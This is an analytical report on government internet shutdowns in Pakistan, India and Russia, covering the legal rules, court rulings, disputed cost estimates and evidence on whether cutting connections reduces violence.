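From mid-2024, Pakistanis complained of slow connections and trouble sending pictures and voice notes. Officials blamed damaged submarine cables and heavy VPN use. According to Freedom House (2025), an American group that rates countries' internet freedom, researchers traced the problem to new filtering equipment from a Chinese company.

Cable faults and government firewall tests may each partly explain the slow internet. *Pakistan's Digital Dilemma*, from MHRC, a research centre at the Lahore university LUMS, says that two of the country's seven international cables malfunctioned in August 2024, and that the government was testing a national firewall in July and August. But users were still reporting slow speeds in December.

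The government never acknowledged a restriction behind the slowdowns, so there was no order for a court to examine and no defined area or end date to dispute. An AI company under official pressure could similarly make a model slower or less capable without a published order, and users would find it hard to prove that the government was responsible.

VPNs helped people get round the filters, but according to the Internet Society's *Pakistan's Open, Globally-Connected Internet is Under Threat*, some users had to spend up to 7% of the average monthly income on them. In November 2024 the government threatened to block unregistered VPNs but dropped the plan, reportedly because the law ministry found no legal power to do it, according to Freedom House's *Pakistan*.

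### Balochistan

The longest suspensions have been in Balochistan, Pakistan's largest province by area and one of its poorest, where separatist militants have fought the state for decades. The authorities cut the internet there from 16 July to 21 August 2024, during protests in the port of Gwadar by the Baloch Yakjehti Committee, a rights movement. They suspended mobile internet again that November, after militant attacks. Officials said the cut was temporary and would end when security improved, but their statement did not list the areas that would lose service. The Internet Society's *Internet services suspended in Balochistan, Pakistan, November 2024* mentions news reports that service came back for three hours on 2 April 2025 before going off again.

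On 6 August 2025 the provincial government ordered a suspension across the province, this time with an end date of 31 August. The head of a consumer group petitioned the Balochistan High Court, arguing that traders, students and schools relied on mobile data. On 14 August the judges ordered the government to restore service in areas "with no security threats", according to Digital Rights Monitor's *Balochistan court orders restoration of mobile internet* (2025).

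This was the most direct attempt by any Pakistani court to narrow a shutdown, but it left the government to decide which areas were safe, and a week later most people were still offline. On 21 August the judges refused a request for more time and gave officials two hours. Quetta, the provincial capital, and several towns near the Afghan and Iranian borders came back online that day, according to Dawn's *Restoration of mobile data services in Balochistan underway on BHC orders* (2025). Dawn also reported that the petitioner told the court that Qila Abdullah, one of the areas that had lost service, had no major security problems. If so, the original shutdown order was wider than its purpose required.

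Mobile internet went off again across the province late on 29 August, eight days after the court's deadline. Aaj TV (2025) reported that officials gave no explanation at first and then produced a new notification citing security. The court's order to end the earlier suspension evidently did not prevent this one. Another outage in the province lasted a week that November, according to Dawn's *Shrinking freedoms* (2025).

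The shutdowns have continued in 2026. In June the provincial government cut mobile and internet services in Quetta for a religious procession, while neighbouring Khyber Pakhtunkhwa announced full cuts in some areas and partial ones in others (Pakistan Today, *Mobile curbs imposed in Quetta, KP for Muharram*, 2026). By then, mobile internet had been off for two months in parts of Lower South Waziristan, a district on the Afghan border (Pakistan Today, *South Waziristan internet outage hits students, traders*, 2026). In August the authorities cut mobile and internet services in Quetta and other parts of Balochistan, citing looming security threats.

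These suspensions look very different from those the Supreme Court approved. Bandial contrasted brief, local cuts with the long, extensive ones that belong under a proclaimed emergency. A two-month cut lasts about as long as an emergency can without parliament's approval. Panjgur, a district of Balochistan, had been without mobile internet for four years by August 2025, a resident told Global Voices (*The politics and people behind Balochistan, Pakistan’s internet shutdowns*, 2025).

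### The $1.62 billion estimate

Top10VPN estimates that 18 shutdowns cost Pakistan $1.62 billion in 2024. Dawn reported that, in the site's data, the block of X accounted for $1.34 billion of this and 864 hours without internet in Balochistan that summer accounted for $11.8 million. Blocking X, which anyone with a VPN could still use, appears to have cost about 114 times as much as five weeks without internet in Balochistan.

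The figures are easy to reconstruct from the daily rates and the number of days. *Disconnected Progress* (2025), by ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, gives the COST calculator's daily rates for Pakistan as $53.2 million for a national blackout and $4.2 million for a block of one service. The period from 18 February to the end of 2024 is 318 days.

> X: 318 days × $4.2 million = $1.34 billion
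>
> Balochistan: $11.8 million ÷ 36 days = $328,000 a day

The block of X lasted almost nine times as long, and its daily rate was almost thirteen times as high. Multiplying the two gives the ratio of 114.

The daily rate for X is high because the formula gives one app the value of nearly all free online services and makes no deduction for VPNs. If, for illustration, X provided a fifth of the value of those services and half its users kept their access through VPNs, the estimate would fall by nine tenths, to $134 million.

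The rate for Balochistan is low because Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2024* scales the cost of regional shutdowns by the region's share of national output. About 6% of Pakistanis live in the province, but its rate of $328,000 a day is only 0.6% of the rate for a national blackout. Some of the difference may be because the shutdown didn't reach everyone in the province, and the rest reflects the province's low recorded output. By this method, disconnecting a poor region costs almost nothing, and disconnecting Panjgur, where most people already had no mobile internet, would cost even less.

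ITIF repeated the estimate with the Internet Society's NetLoss calculator, which puts the cost at $19.1 million a day for a national blackout of Pakistan and $2.6 million a day for a block of one service. ITIF took the durations from Top10VPN and scaled the cost of regional blackouts by the number of users affected. The change of calculator nearly halved the total, to $892 million, of which $821 million came from social media blocks and $71 million from blackouts. The share from social media blocks rose from 84% to 92%. ITIF separately estimates that the block of X cost $405 million, about half of what the $2.6 million daily rate implies.

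The two calculators' estimates differ much more for 2023. NetLoss's estimate of the cost of the May shutdown was just over $17 million, according to CircleID. Top10VPN's total for Pakistan that year was $237.6 million, according to Digital Rights Foundation's *Internet Shutdowns Cost Pakistan US$1.62 Billion*. That total includes any other shutdowns in 2023, but at COST's daily rate, a four-day national blackout alone would come to $213 million.

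The Pakistan Software Houses Association (P@SHA) warned that slow speeds and restrictions on VPNs could cause losses of up to $150 million a year, about 5% of Pakistan's IT exports of $3.2 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2024. Its chairman said that each hour of shutdown could cost more than $1 million. Spread over about 2,000 working hours, the exports come to $1.6 million an hour, so the chairman's figure is plausible during office hours if companies lose most of what they would have earned and never catch up, but it is far too high at night.

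| Estimate | What it covers | Method | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.62 billion, Top10VPN | 18 shutdowns in 2024 | COST daily rates multiplied by duration | Reviews VPNs |
| $892 million, ITIF | The same shutdowns | NetLoss daily rates multiplied by Top10VPN's durations | Promotes policies that favour technology |
| About $17 million, Internet Society | The May 2023 shutdown | NetLoss | Campaigns for an open internet |
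| Up to $150 million a year, P@SHA | Software and IT companies | The industry's own projection | Represents those companies |

P@SHA's estimate and Top10VPN's mostly describe different events. ITIF counts 14 blackouts and four social media blocks among Top10VPN's 18 shutdowns, which leaves out the slowdowns that most worried software companies. Top10VPN's total, the best-known figure for Pakistan's losses, therefore omits a problem that exporters said was driving clients away, though it includes a large and doubtful sum for X.

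A commentary on Pakistan in the Internet Society's *The Cost of Internet Shutdown* suggests that some people may have exaggerated the short-term losses, and that the greater danger is losing the confidence of investors who already fear a default. This is plausible, but none of the four estimates in the table measures the effect on investors' confidence.

### Who lost what

Mobile operators lose sales whenever the PTA suspends service. CM Pak argued in court that the PTA had a duty to see that licensees earned a reasonable return. Operators are well placed to challenge orders because they can afford lawyers and have a direct financial reason to sue. But CM Pak did not challenge the 2009 directive for about seven years, perhaps because the PTA also controlled its licence.

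During a shutdown, the treasury loses the tax on calls and data that operators would have sold. This probably does little to restrain the interior ministry, since the loss reduces general revenue rather than the ministry's own budget. Blocking the platform X affects operators and tax receipts less, because customers keep buying data and may use more of it with a VPN.

Exporters and freelancers depend on foreign clients, who can easily go elsewhere. P@SHA's chairman cited one call centre that lost $2 million to the disruptions. Pakistan has about 2.37 million freelancers, and at least a quarter of them have no other source of income, according to MHRC at LUMS. Freelancers reported a 70% drop in work opportunities, although it is unclear how many people were asked or what else had changed. Shahzaib Mustafa, a freelancer in Okara, had earned at least $10,000 over six years on the marketplace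 Fiverr. Slow connections made it hard to meet deadlines, and several long-standing clients left. These losses can outlast the disruption because clients who find a reliable supplier in another country have no particular reason to come back.

Ride-hailing drivers and delivery riders lose their income as soon as mobile data is cut, because their apps can no longer send them customers. A software company may be able to finish its work over a fixed line or at the weekend, but drivers cannot make up missed fares later. Most of the $1.62 billion comes from the block of X, which cost these workers little because their apps kept working. The mobile data suspensions, which took away whole days of their earnings, account for only a small part of the total.

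People in Balochistan have lost the most connection time and have the fewest alternatives. In Panjgur the only substitute for mobile internet is a landline from the former state monopoly, which many households cannot afford. During the August 2026 shutdown, banks in Nushki district had also been closed since 5 August, according to IANS's *People raise concern over communication blackout in Pakistan's Balochistan* (2026), an Indian news agency's summary of reporting by The Express Tribune. Government workers and pensioners there could not withdraw their pay to buy food or medicine, and many people could not bank online because the internet was down in much of the province.

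## India's written limits on shutdown orders and how well they are kept

Pakistan's regulator could cut mobile service with an email, and no rule limited the area or duration. India has had written rules for shutdowns since 2017 and stricter ones since November 2024, and its Supreme Court has added further requirements. *Between Security and Rights* (Gani, 2026), a case study for the National University of Singapore, reports 920 shutdowns in India between 2016 and 2025. State governments usually order them, for a state, a district or a town, and India has never cut off the whole country.

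### The rules of 2017 and 2024

Before 2017, magistrates ordered internet shutdowns under section 144 of the criminal procedure code, a general power to prevent disorder. The Department of Telecommunications' *Temporary Suspension of Telecom Services (Public Emergency or Public Safety) Rules, 2017* gave the decision to home secretaries, the civil servants who run the central and state home departments. The department's *Telecommunications (Temporary Suspension of Services) Rules, 2024*, made under the Telecommunications Act 2023, kept that arrangement and filled several gaps in the 2017 rules.

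| | 2017 rules | 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who may issue an order | A home secretary, or in unavoidable circumstances an authorised joint secretary, whose order lapses unless the home secretary confirms it within 24 hours | The same |
| Reasons | The order must state them | The order must state them and go no further than they require |
| Area and services | No requirement | The order must define both clearly |
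| Alternatives | No requirement | The official must first consider whether other reasonable means would work |
| Time limit | None | 15 days |
| Publication | No requirement | Compulsory |
| Review | A committee meets within five working days and records whether the order is lawful | A committee meets within five days and may set the order aside |

Under the act, an order requires a public emergency or a public safety interest, and the suspension must be "necessary or expedient" for an aim such as state security or public order, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Rules and Regulations Review*. "Expedient" is a weak standard because it covers measures that are merely useful.

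The review committee consists of three senior civil servants from the government that issued the order. The home secretary cannot be a member, but the committee includes no judges or outsiders. Its deadline is also too late for short orders, because a 24-hour suspension will have expired before a committee that meets on the fifth day can set it aside. An appeal under the AI Kill Switch Act could have the same problem.

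The 15-day limit applies to each order, and the rules don't stop a home secretary from issuing another when one expires. They also don't require exemptions for hospitals or cash machines, which even Uganda's directive included.

### Anuradha Bhasin v Union of India

On 4 August 2019 the Indian government cut landlines, mobile phones and the internet in the Kashmir valley. It was about to revoke the constitutional autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir, a state of 12.5 million people that Pakistan also claims, and it expected unrest. Six days later Anuradha Bhasin, executive editor of the *Kashmir Times*, petitioned the Supreme Court because she could not publish the paper's edition in Srinagar, the valley's main city.

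The Supreme Court of India decided *Anuradha Bhasin v. Union of India* on 10 January 2020, more than five months into the shutdown. The three judges held that the constitution protects speech and trade over the internet, so any suspension must be proportionate. They left open whether internet access is itself a right, because no lawyer had argued that it was.

Courts differ on how strictly to apply the necessity step of the proportionality test. German courts ask whether a less restrictive measure would have been equally effective. Governments nearly always pass, because a narrower measure is usually at least slightly less effective. The Canadian test, as the Indian judges read it, does not require the alternative to be equally effective, so almost any government could fail it.

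Indian law takes a middle course, which the court took from the legal scholar David Bilchitz. Under it, officials list the feasible alternatives and keep those that would achieve the aim "in a real and substantial manner". They then weigh how much each would achieve against how much it would restrict people's rights. Under this test, a block of social media might have been the right measure for Kashmir even if it stopped slightly fewer rumours than a blackout.

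The judges applied the principle directly to scope. The severity of an order, its area and its duration must all match what the emergency actually requires, and officials should consider a complete suspension only if it is unavoidable. The court also dealt with gaps in the 2017 rules:

- **Duration:** The title of the rules called suspensions "temporary", but the text set no limit. The court held that an indefinite suspension is unlawful.
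- **Publication:** The rules did not mention it. The judges read in a duty to publish every order, so that the people it affects can challenge it in court.
- **Periodic review:** The committee must look at a continuing suspension again within seven working days of each review, and must ask whether it is still proportionate.

Still, the court did not restore internet service in Kashmir. The government had shown it only eight orders, four by police inspectors-general and four by the home department confirming them. The government said there were too many others to produce, and that officials changed them daily. The judges rejected this excuse, but then gave the missing orders as a reason for not restoring service, since they could not tell which orders were in force. They also accepted that public safety might still be in danger, and noted the government's assurance that it was already relaxing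 the restrictions. They told officials to review their own orders and revoke any that did not comply.

The burden of proof was on the government, but it gained from its own failure to produce evidence, because judges understandably hesitate to overrule a security measure when they know only part of the facts. The court did hold missing evidence against Bhasin. It declined to rule that the shutdown had violated press freedom, partly because she had not shown that other newspapers had stopped printing too.

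Mukhopadhyay and Gupta (2020), who were counsel for one of the parties, argue in *Jammu & Kashmir Internet Restrictions Cases* that the judges could at least have ruled on the eight orders they had. The petitioners had objected that the 2017 rules did not allow a police inspector-general to suspend telecom services. The judges did not answer this narrow question of law, which required no assessment of the danger in Kashmir.

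### How Kashmir came back online

The government had told the court that it could not block only some websites, because an attempt in 2017 had failed. The judges replied that it should have tried to find out whether blocking only social media was feasible. Four days after the ruling, the government began to allow internet access with social media blocked.

It did this with a whitelist, which blocks every site that officials have not approved. A whitelist is far more restrictive than an ordinary block, but it is also easier to enforce because unlisted VPN servers are blocked by default.

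Most of the dates below come from the Supreme Court of India's second ruling on the restrictions, *Foundation for Media Professionals v. Union Territory of Jammu and Kashmir* (2020).

| Date | What changed for users |
|---|---|
| 4 August 2019 | People in the Kashmir valley lost landlines, mobile calls, texts and all internet access |
| By mid-October 2019 | Some landlines and mobile calls worked again |
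| 14 January 2020 | Hospitals and other essential institutions in Kashmir got filtered fixed lines. In five districts of Jammu, the region to the south, customers with monthly phone contracts could open permitted sites over 2G |
| 18 January 2020 | Software companies got fixed lines. 2G data reached the rest of Jammu and two districts of Kashmir |
| 24 January 2020 | 2G data reached every district, for contract customers and for prepaid customers whose identity the operator had verified. Social media and VPNs were still off limits |
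| 31 January to 24 February 2020 | The list of permitted sites grew from 329 to 1,674 |
| 4 March 2020 | All sites became available, at 2G speed on phones and on fixed lines tied to a registered device |
| 5 February 2021 | The restrictions ended |

The first steps helped institutions more than individuals. A hospital could use its systems, and a phone customer could perhaps check a bank balance, but nobody could legally send a WhatsApp message until March. Even the permitted sites may not have worked properly, because web pages load images and code from many other addresses, which would also have needed to be on the list.

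After 4 March, the remaining restriction was the 2G speed limit. Three weeks later, the whole country went into lockdown because of COVID-19. A 2G connection carries text messages and simple pages, but not video lessons or video calls with a doctor. Officials pointed out that people could download health information over 2G, that schools were teaching by television and radio, and that fixed lines had no speed limit. But the region had about 73 mobile internet subscribers for every fixed-line subscriber, according to Mukhopadhyay and Gupta.

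An association of journalists asked the court to restore 4G, or at least to confine the slow speeds to troubled districts. In May 2020 the same three judges observed that the orders covered the entire territory without stating why every district needed them. By the government's own figures, 99 of the 108 militant incidents since August 2019 had taken place in Kashmir and only nine in Jammu, yet both regions had the same 2G limit.

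The Supreme Court of India again declined to decide and referred the question to a special committee headed by the central government's home secretary, whose ministry was defending the restrictions in court. The committee met twice and postponed a decision on 4G for two months. The government offered to show the minutes only to the judges, in a sealed envelope.

Officials therefore went from allowing no sites to allowing all of them within 50 days of the first ruling's whitelist, but they kept mobile internet slow for another eleven months. Gani counts 552 days of restrictions in all. The case study also cites losses of $2.4 billion and 500,000 jobs in the first five months. The internet shutdown cannot account for all of these losses, because the authorities also restricted movement and banned public gatherings in those months.

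### Whether officials follow the rules

Publication is the easiest requirement to check, and many states have ignored it. *Curtains over Connectivity* (Maheshwari and Daka, 2024) reports that trackers recorded 428 shutdowns between 2020 and 2024, and that most of the state governments responsible did not publish their orders. A parliamentary committee found in 2021 that the central government kept no records of the shutdowns that states ordered, so it could not supply the missing information.

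When orders are secret, even basic facts are open to dispute. The government's lawyer told the Supreme Court of India that the authorities had never restricted the internet in Jammu. Mukhopadhyay and Gupta, citing an affidavit from the regional government, write that Jammu had lost internet access along with Kashmir. The order of 14 January 2020, which gave customers in five Jammu districts slow access to permitted sites, supports their account.

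Since the 2024 rules made publication compulsory, compliance seems to have improved in some places. The tracker internetshutdowns.in links to the orders for several shutdowns in October 2025, including a 36-hour cut in Cuttack after clashes at a religious procession. But when students protested in Delhi in July 2026 over a leaked exam paper, the authorities again suspended mobile internet around the protest sites. Sinha (2026) writes in *India's CJP Protests Meet Internet Shutdowns and Pervasive Surveillance* that governments often still withhold orders or publish them afterwards, too late for a court to stop the shutdown.

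Sinha also reports that the authorities tended to cut off whole districts under the old rules but targeted much smaller areas in Delhi, and attributes the change to the new requirement to define the area. This is some evidence that written limits can change what officials do, but it comes from one commentator's account of one set of protests. A government trying to stop people filming the police may want to cut off only a small area around a demonstration anyway.

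The time limit has had less effect, because officials can issue one short order after another. On 8 December 2025 the state of Odisha suspended internet and social media services in Malkangiri district for 24 hours after two villages clashed. It extended the suspension by 18 hours the next day and by 24 hours the day after, according to internetshutdowns.in. Each order was well under the 15-day limit, and the three combined were shorter than the period within which the review committee must meet.

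There may be good reason to extend a suspension a day at a time, since the government then has to reconsider it every day instead of taking all 15 days at the start. But daily renewal restrains officials only if somebody examines each extension. Although the Anuradha Bhasin judgment called repeated orders under section 144 an abuse of power, neither it nor the 2024 rules describe repeated internet suspensions that way.

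Officials' reasons for shutdowns do not always fit the grounds in the act. Human Rights Watch's *India* counts 127 shutdowns outside Jammu and Kashmir between the 2020 ruling and the end of 2022. State governments ordered 54 because of protests, 18 because of communal violence and 37, or 29%, to prevent cheating in exams. It is hard to see an exam as a public emergency, and invigilators could search candidates for phones or jam the signal in exam halls without disconnecting a whole district.

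A stated reason can also show that an order is too wide. In April 2026 officials in Assam suspended mobile internet in two districts for nearly four days after violence in one of them. The Internet Society's *Internet suspended in Assam, India* (2026) reports that their notification cited the risk of inflammatory content on WhatsApp, Facebook, X, YouTube and Instagram. If those five services were the problem, the obvious alternative was to block only them and leave payments and everything else running. Users could have got round such a block with VPNs, making it less effective than the shutdown, but Bilchitz's test does not require an alternative to be equally effective.

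India had 65 shutdowns in 2025, fewer than Myanmar's 95 and down from 84 in 2022. The 2024 rules may have contributed to the decline, or 2025 may have been a calmer year in the states that cut the internet most. The number of orders is a poor measure of scope, because an order covering a few streets in Delhi counts the same as one covering an entire state.

Politics seems to influence where shutdowns happen. Miner (2025), in *Strategic disruptions*, tested whether Indian governments impose shutdowns impartially in response to threats, and found more of them where the ruling party has less support, which fits the targeting of political opponents. An order can name its area, state a reason and end on time even if the government would not have issued it in an area that supports the ruling party.

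### Whether shutdowns reduce violence

A shutdown can only be proportionate if it achieves something, and the 2021 parliamentary committee found that no government body had studied whether shutdowns work. Officials argue that rumours on messaging apps start riots and that cutting the connection stops the rumours. In Kashmir, they also said militants used the internet to coordinate and recruit, and people outside India were sending messages to provoke unrest. They said the police could not separate troublemakers from everyone else.

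The argument is plausible, but the evidence officials gave the court does not test it. They cited the 108 militant incidents as proof that the danger continued. All of them took place while the restrictions were in force, so they might equally suggest that the restrictions were not working. Supporting either conclusion would require an estimate of how many incidents there would have been without the restrictions. The petitioners' argument had the same flaw. They said terrorism had declined since the internet came to Kashmir, but much else had changed over those years.

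*Of Blackouts and Bandhs* (Rydzak, 2019) was an early attempt to measure how shutdowns affect protest. It combined daily records of thousands of protests across India's 36 states and territories in 2016 with the places, dates and durations of shutdowns, then compared how protests developed with and without a connection. During a shutdown, each successive day of protest brought more violence than usual (Rydzak, *From Sri Lanka to Kashmir, shutting down social media actually fuels more*, ThePrint). The effect on peaceful protest was inconsistent.

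Rydzak attributes this to peaceful marches needing more coordination than riots. Organisers have to agree on a route and keep people to it. When they cannot reach each other, a crowd may turn to tactics that need less planning. A blackout could therefore suppress the least harmful kind of protest.

The timing of shutdowns complicates the comparison, as it does for estimates of cost. If officials cut the internet when they expect the worst violence, shutdowns will be correlated with violence even if they prevent some of it. The results are therefore better evidence that shutdowns don't reliably calm protests than that shutdowns cause riots.

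A later study gives officials some support. *Online speech and communal conflict* (Schutte, Karell and Barrett, 2025) compared 22.4 million posts from Koo, a social network popular with Hindu nationalists, with 99 recorded attacks on Muslims and Christians in ten northern and central states between September 2020 and February 2022. It measured how common two groups of hashtags were each day and whether attacks followed the next day. One group praised the god Ram in a phrase that some attackers have used as a battle cry. The other invoked Kabir, a 15th-century saint associated with harmony between Hindus and Muslims.

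More posts with the Ram hashtags preceded more attacks, and more posts about Kabir preceded fewer. Both relationships disappeared during internet outages. The Peace Research Institute Oslo, where Schutte works, concluded in its summary that the absence of internet access "effectively halted this cycle" of speech and violence.

That conclusion is too strong. The result suggests that a shutdown breaks the link between posts and attacks, as officials hope. But the total number of attacks could stay the same or rise for other reasons, and a shutdown would also block the conciliatory posts. The data include only 99 attacks, so few can have happened during outages, and a correlation can easily disappear in so small a sample. Schutte and colleagues also treat the outages as unrelated to the violence, but according to the institute's summary they were government shutdowns, which officials often order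 because of violence.

The Ram hashtags in the study were mostly expressions of faith, with no threats or false claims, so a platform that removed hate speech and misinformation would have left them up. If such posts do contribute to attacks, officials have a better argument that content moderation, a narrower measure, cannot replace a shutdown.

*Conflict, Economic Activities and the Internet* (Adhya, 2026) gives indirect evidence on the cost of leaving the internet on. It uses the brightness of night-time lights to measure economic activity in India from 2019 to 2023. Religious riots reduced activity on this measure by about 20% over the following year, and faster mobile internet made the loss 1.2 to 5.1 percentage points larger. But the study compares places with faster and slower connections over a year, so it does not show that a two-day shutdown would have prevented any of the damage.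 A shutdown would also have had costs of its own, including lost wages for day labourers who could not find work without a phone.

People also adapt to shutdowns, as the students in Delhi did in 2026 when they turned to apps that pass messages between nearby phones over Bluetooth and need no network. Organised protesters can install such an app before a march, but a shopkeeper or a patient in the same streets has no reason to and loses service.

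State governments could produce much better evidence than this. They know the hours and districts of every shutdown, and their police record when and where violence happens. Researchers with both sets of records could compare violence just inside and just outside a shutdown's boundary, as Gunsilius and Van Dijcke did for shopping in Rajasthan.

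## Russia's repeated shutdowns since 2025

High costs do not seem to have deterred Russian officials from repeated shutdowns, just as written rules have not stopped Indian officials from issuing one short order after another. Top10VPN estimates that Russian shutdowns cost $11.9 billion in 2025, over six times the figure for any other country, but the shutdowns continued throughout 2026.

### Mobile internet cuts and drone attacks

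Na Svyazi, a Russian monitoring project that relies largely on user reports, recorded 10 shutdowns in the country from January to April 2025. It recorded 69 in May, 662 in June and 2,099 in July, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia breaks world record for imposed online blackouts in July* (2025). Officials restricted mobile internet in and around Moscow for the Victory Day celebrations in May, then cut it in one region after another, often leaving home broadband on. Kohanets, in *Russia Recorded Nearly 12,000 Internet Shutdowns Since May 2025, Report Says*, puts the project's total from May to 29 December at 11,903 shutdowns and reports that 75 regions were affected on 20 August alone.

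The official reason for the shutdowns is that Ukrainian drones can use mobile networks to navigate. *Internet Down, Voting On* (Russian Election Monitor, 2026) reports that when the news outlet The Insider checked the early shutdowns, only about 40% coincided with drone attacks. Officials may have ordered some of the others ahead of attacks that never came. That explanation is less convincing for Chukotka, a region facing Alaska that also lost service, because *Russia's record war on connectivity* (Access Now, 2025) lists it among the regions with no history of drone attacks. Russian campaigners also doubt that the shutdowns work, since drones do not necessarily need mobile internet.

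Access Now's annual report, *Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), attributes the shutdowns to an "uncoordinated web of authorities". Campaigners suspect that some regional officials cut the internet to show the Kremlin they are doing something about drones. This is believable because a governor who leaves the network on before a strike risks being blamed for it. That blame is much more likely to end a career than an unnecessary shutdown that leaves local people without card payments or taxi rides for a day.

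Some of the harm was worse than lost sales. People took buses to the next town to find a working cash machine. In the city of Izhevsk, a shutdown meant to defend against drones reportedly disabled a factory's air-raid alarm shortly before a drone strike killed three people there. The loss of the alarm may have raised the death toll.

### The list of approved sites

In September 2025 operators began keeping a list of approved sites reachable during mobile internet shutdowns, much as officials had done in Kashmir. The list had grown to more than 900 services by November 2026, according to *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026) in the business daily Коммерсантъ. It includes the search and taxi company Yandex, the online marketplace Ozon, the government services portal and the national instant payment system. The digital ministry compiles the list from popular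 Russian sites and proposals by public authorities, and clears it with the security agencies. The minister, Maksut Shadaev, said the list had nearly reached the limit of what operators could handle.

The approved lists still had large gaps. *Россияне массово отказываются от мобильного интернета* (2026), from the technology site CNews, found that as of July 2026 none of the four biggest operators let customers reach Sberbank, a bank with more than 100 million clients, when access was limited to the approved list. A list also blocks the alternatives people would use when an approved service fails. In Pedler's *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (2026), a man who travels around Russia for work said that people could not order groceries or call a taxi after an attack on Yandex's data centres, because Yandex's rivals were not on the list.

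More than 60% of mobile internet sessions in the first half of 2026 took place under restrictions, according to Коммерсантъ's *Более 60% мобильных интернет-сессий в первом полугодии проходило с ограничениями* (2026). Mobile data use fell as a result. Customers of the operator Sbermobile used over 40% less mobile data than a year earlier in the Voronezh, Ivanovo, Kursk and Krasnodar regions, and 30% less in Moscow. These are observed changes, unlike the cost estimates, but they come from one operator. Some of the drop was probably due to people switching to home Wi-Fi, or to the government's blocking of WhatsApp and restrictions on Telegram.

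By late 2026 the scope of a shutdown depended heavily on where it happened. *Moscow faces internet disruptions as foreign leaders gather for summits* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a restriction that the ministry announced for central Moscow from 27 to 29 October, during which calls, Wi-Fi and approved sites were to keep working. The announcement named the area, the dates and the services, which is more than most Indian or Pakistani orders have done. In Vologda region, by contrast, a resident told Pedler that mobile internet was practically always off around his mother's workplace, including approved sites. The operator told the family that it was following orders from above. In some smaller towns, such as Murom, people can reportedly reach only approved sites.

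Amnezia, a VPN provider, recorded 80 disruptions in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October 2026, some of which affected several regions or operators at once. On 23 November people in Moscow and St Petersburg reported further disruptions. Antipov (2026), in *«Белый список» не спас, домашний Wi-Fi тоже подводит*, writes that customers of all five operators complained, and that neither approved sites nor home Wi-Fi worked reliably. The cause was unknown, according to Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026). It may have been an ordinary fault, but shutdowns are common and mostly unannounced, so customers have no good way to tell the difference.

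Public bodies seem to expect more shutdowns. Their purchases of landline phones tripled in the first eight months of 2026, according to Euronews' *Russia’s internet shutdowns push state firms back to landlines* (2026). The head of Rostelecom, the state-controlled phone company, advised people to keep a landline at home "like a fire extinguisher".

### The 16-kilobyte limit

Since 9 June 2025 Russian operators have also throttled a large part of the foreign web, on fixed lines as well as phones. The main target is Cloudflare, an American company that delivers and protects other firms' websites. *Russian Internet users are unable to access the open Internet* (Tremante and Starzak), Cloudflare's own account, explains that operators let through roughly the first 10 to 14 packets, about 16 kilobytes, and then block the connection. The limit applies to each file. A short piece of text may arrive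 whole, but most photographs and much of the code that makes a page work are larger, so the page starts to load and then stalls. Customers of at least three other hosting companies, Hetzner, DigitalOcean and OVH, have had similar trouble.

The technique is precise but very wide in scope. It affects websites based on which company delivers them, regardless of content, so a foreign shop and a banned newspaper stall in the same way. The Russian government had sent Cloudflare no explanation. As with Pakistan's slowdowns in 2024, there was no published order whose aim or end date anyone could challenge.

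### Counting shutdowns and their cost

Three trackers give very different numbers of shutdowns for Russia in 2025 because they count different things. Access Now lists 17 that Russian authorities imposed inside the country, Top10VPN lists 57, and Na Svyazi recorded nearly 12,000. Na Svyazi's July figure averages 68 a day, so the tracker probably counts a region again for each day the region loses service. Top10VPN merges similar outages that happen at the same time. Access Now includes only the cases it has verified, and its *Breaking records, breaking connections* (2026) acknowledges that partners have reported hundreds to thousands more.

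This affects how to interpret Access Now's worldwide total, which rose 3% to 313 in 2025. If Access Now counted each of Na Svyazi's cases as a separate shutdown, its total would be about 39 times as high. The published rise is therefore very weak evidence of how often governments cut the internet. The counts are better evidence of how widely shutdowns have spread and how long they last. Seven countries had their first recorded shutdown in 2025, bringing the number of countries with recorded shutdowns since 2016 to 100, and 75 of the year's shutdowns were still in force at the start of 2026.

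Top10VPN's yearly cost totals measure something else again.

| Year | Shutdowns | World total | Costliest country | Its share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 134 | $8.07 billion | Iraq, $2.3 billion | 29% |
| 2020 | 93 | $4.01 billion | India, $2.8 billion | 70% |
| 2021 | 51 | $5.62 billion | Myanmar, $2.8 billion | 50% |
| 2022 | 114 | $24.61 billion | Russia, $21.59 billion | 88% |
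| 2023 | 196 | $9.13 billion | Russia, $4.02 billion | 44% |
| 2024 | 167 | $7.69 billion | Pakistan, $1.62 billion | 21% |
| 2025 | 212 | $19.7 billion | Russia, $11.9 billion | 60% |

The estimates scale with GDP and duration, so one long restriction in a large country adds more to the total cost than dozens of short ones in small countries. As a result, shutdowns cost more in 2021, the year with the fewest, than in 2020, and between 2022 and 2023 their number rose by 72% while the cost fell by 63%.

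Russia's estimated cost fell in 2023 because its bans on Facebook and other platforms, which drove the 2022 total, dropped out of the calculation after 365 days. Russia did not lift the bans. In the rest of the world, the estimated cost rose that year from $3.0 billion to $5.1 billion.

Russia also accounts for most of the 2025 increase in the global cost of shutdowns. Without Russia, the total would have been $7.8 billion, about the same as in 2024.

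The 16-kilobyte limit accounts for $3.73 billion of Top10VPN's $11.9 billion estimate for Russia, or about $18 million a day if it ran from 9 June to the end of the year. The COST calculator has no category for a connection that works for a moment and then stops, so Top10VPN treated the limit as a block of a platform and calls the result a "high-level approximation". The actual loss could be larger, because Cloudflare delivers business software and online shops as well as social media, or smaller, because many users had VPNs and some sites could move to Russian hosts.

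The cost of the mobile cuts was also hard to estimate because there were so many small ones. Top10VPN cites an estimate of more than 600 local incidents over the summer, whereas Na Svyazi recorded 2,761 in June and July alone. Because overlapping restrictions count separately, Russia's total for the year reached 37,166 hours, according to Eco-Business. The published method also does not deduct the services that stayed available on the approved list. The $11.9 billion estimate is good evidence that Russia's losses were large by international standards, but the true amount could easily be half that or double.

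### Whether narrower tools lead to more shutdowns

Large losses did not stop Russian officials from cutting the internet, but they may have changed how officials do it. The approved list keeps payments and taxis running, and the government would have had little reason to build it if nobody there cared about the losses. A narrower tool reduces the harm from each order and therefore the complaints, so officials may issue more orders, or leave them in place longer, until the total harm is as great as before. Top10VPN makes part of this argument about the 16-kilobyte limit, which it thinks carries a lower "political cost" than an open ban.

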